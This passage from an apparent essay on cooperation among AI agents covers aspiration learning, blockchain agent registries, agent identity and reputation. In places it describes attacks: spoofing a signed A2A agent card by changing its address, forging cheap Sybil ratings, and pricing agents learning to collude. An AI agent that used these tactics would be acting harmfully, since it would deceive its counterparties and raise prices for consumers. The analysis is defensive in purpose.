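The situation is worse if only one side forgets. Suppose an agent always cooperates and keeps no memory between tasks, while its partner is an aspiration learner with an aspiration level of 2. The partner gets 3 when it cooperates and 4 when it defects. Both payoffs exceed its aspiration, but 4 reinforces defection twice as strongly as 3 reinforces cooperation. If the partner settles into defection, the forgetful agent will get 0 in every task and still cooperate in the next. Someone who sees the results of many tasks, such as the company that runs the agent, would have to notice the pattern.

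### Agents with private memory on an open market

An agent may keep its state but rarely meet the same partner twice. Among strangers, a large population of win-stay, lose-shift players cooperates about half the time, and Macy and Flache's players cooperate about 37% of the time.

Real markets for agents may be so large that the same two agents rarely meet again. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied registries on three blockchains where anyone can list an agent. They counted more than 170,000 registered agents by May 2026, but most were placeholders. Multiplying their totals by the share of agents with a valid registration file and a live service gives roughly 12,000 such agents. If these met at random, an agent would have less than a 1% chance of meeting the same partner again in its next hundred encounters.

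Agents can choose their partners instead of meeting at random. An agent that keeps the address of a partner who satisfied it can go back, and under A2A the partner can accept or reject the new task. This resembles the option to leave, which helps win-stay, lose-shift players form lasting pairs. If the comparison holds, an agent's private memory would be most useful as a short list of addresses to return to. The comparison fails if the service behind an address starts afresh each time, or if a seller has so many customers that losing one makes no difference to it.

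Some apparent strangers may also be repeated partners. On Ethereum, the blockchain where these registries first appeared, Xiong and colleagues found that 1% of the wallets owned 58.5% of the registered agents. An agent that deals with ten identities may be dealing with one owner. If that owner's agents share a state, the agent dealing with them is in much the same position as Alf and Beth.

### Many copies trained on pooled outcomes

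A company could run thousands of copies of one model and train the next version on the results of their encounters. The state would then survive in the shared weights, even if every copy forgot its own encounters. The copies would also have the same tendency to cooperate, as two of Macy and Flache's players do if they start out equal, so it might seem that they should lock into cooperation.

They wouldn't, if the company averaged the results. The following calculation isn't from a published study and greatly simplifies training. Suppose copies of a model play 1,000 separate one-round matches for the payoffs of the caps, and each copy cooperates with the same probability *p*. The company works out how much Macy and Flache's rule would change *p* after each match, with an aspiration level of 2 and a learning rate *l* of 0.5. It then changes *p* by the average of those 1,000 amounts and repeats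 with the new *p*.

With so many matches, the average is close to its expected value, which is the expression that gave the balance at 0.366 for a pair:

change in *p* ≈ (*l*/2) × (1 − *p*) × (1 − 2*p* − 2*p*²).

The model therefore follows almost the same path every time:

| Updates | Starting from 0.9 | Starting from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
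| 4 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

Once the model's probability of cooperating, *p*, is near 0.366, it will nearly always stay between 0.35 and 0.38. An update based on a single match would move *p* up by 0.16 or down by 0.18 from there, but each update averages over 1,000 matches, so the random part of the change is typically about 0.005. Each update also corrects roughly half of any departure from 0.366.

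If the company updated the model after every match, the model would behave exactly like a fixed pair and would eventually lock in. A fixed pair escapes because a lucky round makes both players more cooperative in the next one. In the pooled version, each lucky match has only a thousandth of that effect, and an unlucky match elsewhere cancels it. A fixed pair starting at 0.9 has a 44% chance of locking in immediately. The pooled copies would have to start at about 0.9999 to have the same chance, because one defection in any of the 1,000 matches counts against all of them.

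Pooling has the same effect as a very low learning rate, even though the rate here is high. But the 37% figure applies only to this rule and these payoffs, and companies don't train language models this way. A policy-gradient method that rewarded each copy for its own payoff would push the model all the way to defection, because defecting scores one point more against the same opponent.

The company could avoid the problem by rewarding each copy for the total payoff of both players. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by one point and raises its partner's by three, so it raises the total by two whatever the partner does, and ordinary training would favour cooperation. Two separate learners can't use this reward, because each sees only its own payoff. But a model trained this way would cooperate with any partner, so an outside agent that always defected could score four points against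 every copy it met. If the copies worked for different customers, those customers might also object to an agent that gave the other side's gains as much weight as their own.

### Identifiers and signed descriptions

Aspiration learners don't need to recognise a partner, but an identifier could help them find a satisfactory one again. It could also let strangers learn how an agent has treated others. Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that each instance of an AI system should have an ID with a unique identifier and linked information, such as a description of the system and a list of past incidents.

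For aspiration learning, it matters whether an agent's identifier stays with its state. If the company wiped an agent's memory but kept its identifier, a partner who used that identifier to find the agent again would meet one with none of its earlier tendencies. Under the proposal, a user who reloads a saved session would get an instance with the old ID, which makes sense because the history is the same. If the user branches the session in two, each branch would get a new ID with a link to the original.

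Existing systems often don't make this distinction. According to Flanagan, participants in a session at a November 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, discussed the difference between identifying a program and identifying one running instance of it. Knowing only which program a partner runs is like seeing a tag. It may help predict the partner's behaviour, but it doesn't show whether this is the agent that cheated someone yesterday.

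A2A agents publish an "agent card", a file that describes what the agent can do and where to reach it. Version 1.0 of the protocol, from March 2026, added a standard way to sign these cards. Ghumare explains that an attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address, so that work goes to the wrong place. A signature exposes the change, but it doesn't show whether the organisation that signed the card is trustworthy. Signing is also optional, according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*.

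Even a genuine card contains only the agent's description of itself, not a record of its conduct. Independent certificates could add such a record, but they don't always attract trustworthy applicants. Chan and colleagues mention TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that the certified websites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

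Another option is to link the agent to a person or company that can answer for it in court. Chan and colleagues call this identity binding and compare it to a car's licence plate. An intermediary could keep the owner's name private and release it only if something went wrong. Identity binding could also help show that an agent made a contract on someone's behalf. Binding contracts require knowing who is bound, and they worked better than any other arrangement in *CoopEval*.

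Official work on agent identity has started with the easier case, agents inside organisations. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out a project on these agents for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), and in November NIST was still planning the demonstration project. Agents inside one organisation are also the most likely to meet repeatedly, so the first standards will cover the agents that least need identifiers to cooperate.

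### Reputation that costs less than a cent

The registries that Xiong and colleagues studied follow ERC-8004, the proposal by De Rossi and colleagues. One registry gives each agent a permanent number, and another collects ratings from the agent's clients. A third, for independent checks of an agent's work, wasn't yet in use on the blockchains they studied.

These registries are probably the closest thing to a public reputation system for AI agents that don't know each other, but their ratings are nearly useless so far. The table gives Xiong and colleagues' figures up to May 2026. A "Sybil" reviewer is one of several identities that the same party appears to control.

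| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback after removing Sybil reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The rules forbid owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can do so from another wallet. According to *AgentValve* (2026), more than 98% of the ratings on each blockchain include neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. It also reports that if clients trusted only agents with an average above 90, a single top rating would lift the median rated agent over that threshold. Anyone who gains more than six cents by cheating a partner could therefore typically afford to forge a new rating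 each time.

Nowak's condition gives a rough idea of how serious this is. With the payoffs of the caps, it requires players to know their partner's reputation more than a third of the time. After Sybil reviews are removed, about 22% of rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and 13% on Base still have any feedback. Both figures are below a third, and they would be lower if they included agents that nobody has rated. Ethereum's figure is 84%, but it counts agents with only one remaining review, which is weak evidence of how an agent behaves. The comparison is only suggestive, because clients on these markets aren't playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with known payoffs.

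New identities are also easy to create. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created nearly half of registered agents, and one transaction created 182. An agent that cheats under one identity can continue under another. According to Ethereum's *ERC-8004* page, owners can also transfer their agents' identities, so a defector could presumably buy one with a good record. In the 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues suggest that people might hesitate to lend an ID because the borrower could ruin its reputation, but a seller wouldn't have that worry.

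The proposal acknowledges that Sybil attacks remain possible, and it relies on others to work out which reviewers to believe. *AgentValve* suggests limiting how much trust honest agents extend to any part of a network. A fraudster could then create any number of identities that vouch for each other without increasing the total that honest agents had put at risk. Newcomers would still need some honest agent to trust them before they had a record.

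Honest ratings might not be enough either. The records in *CoopEval* were accurate, but models that relied on them gained much less from cooperation than models that kept the same partner.

### Privacy and collusion

A reputation system links what an agent did with one partner to what it did with another, and these links threaten privacy. Flanagan imagines someone who asks an agent for a flight under a certain price that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company needs to know all of this, but an identifier that works everywhere could let somebody piece it together. Chan and colleagues add that advertisers or political groups could use such identifiers to influence particular people's agents, and that governments could force companies to reveal users' identities.

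Returning to a good partner requires much less. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes global identifiers, which work anywhere on the internet, from local ones, which work only within one domain. An agent could in principle use a different local identifier with every partner. Each partner would recognize the agent when it came back, but the partners couldn't combine their records. This would support lasting pairs, in which aspiration learners cooperate best, but the agent couldn't carry its reputation to new partners.

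Helping agents form lasting pairs would not prevent collusion, because sellers' agents also need lasting pairs to keep prices high. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists collusion as a danger of systems with many agents and includes a case study of pricing algorithms at German petrol stations. Better identification could make the problem worse. Identical bandit learners with no randomness always learn to cooperate, so a seller that could see which pricing program its rivals used might choose the same one. This is speculative, and stateless Q-learners can keep prices high for a long time without any identifiers. Investigators could also use identifiers to find out which sellers' agents had dealt with each other, although agents that learned to collude from their own profits might never have exchanged a message.
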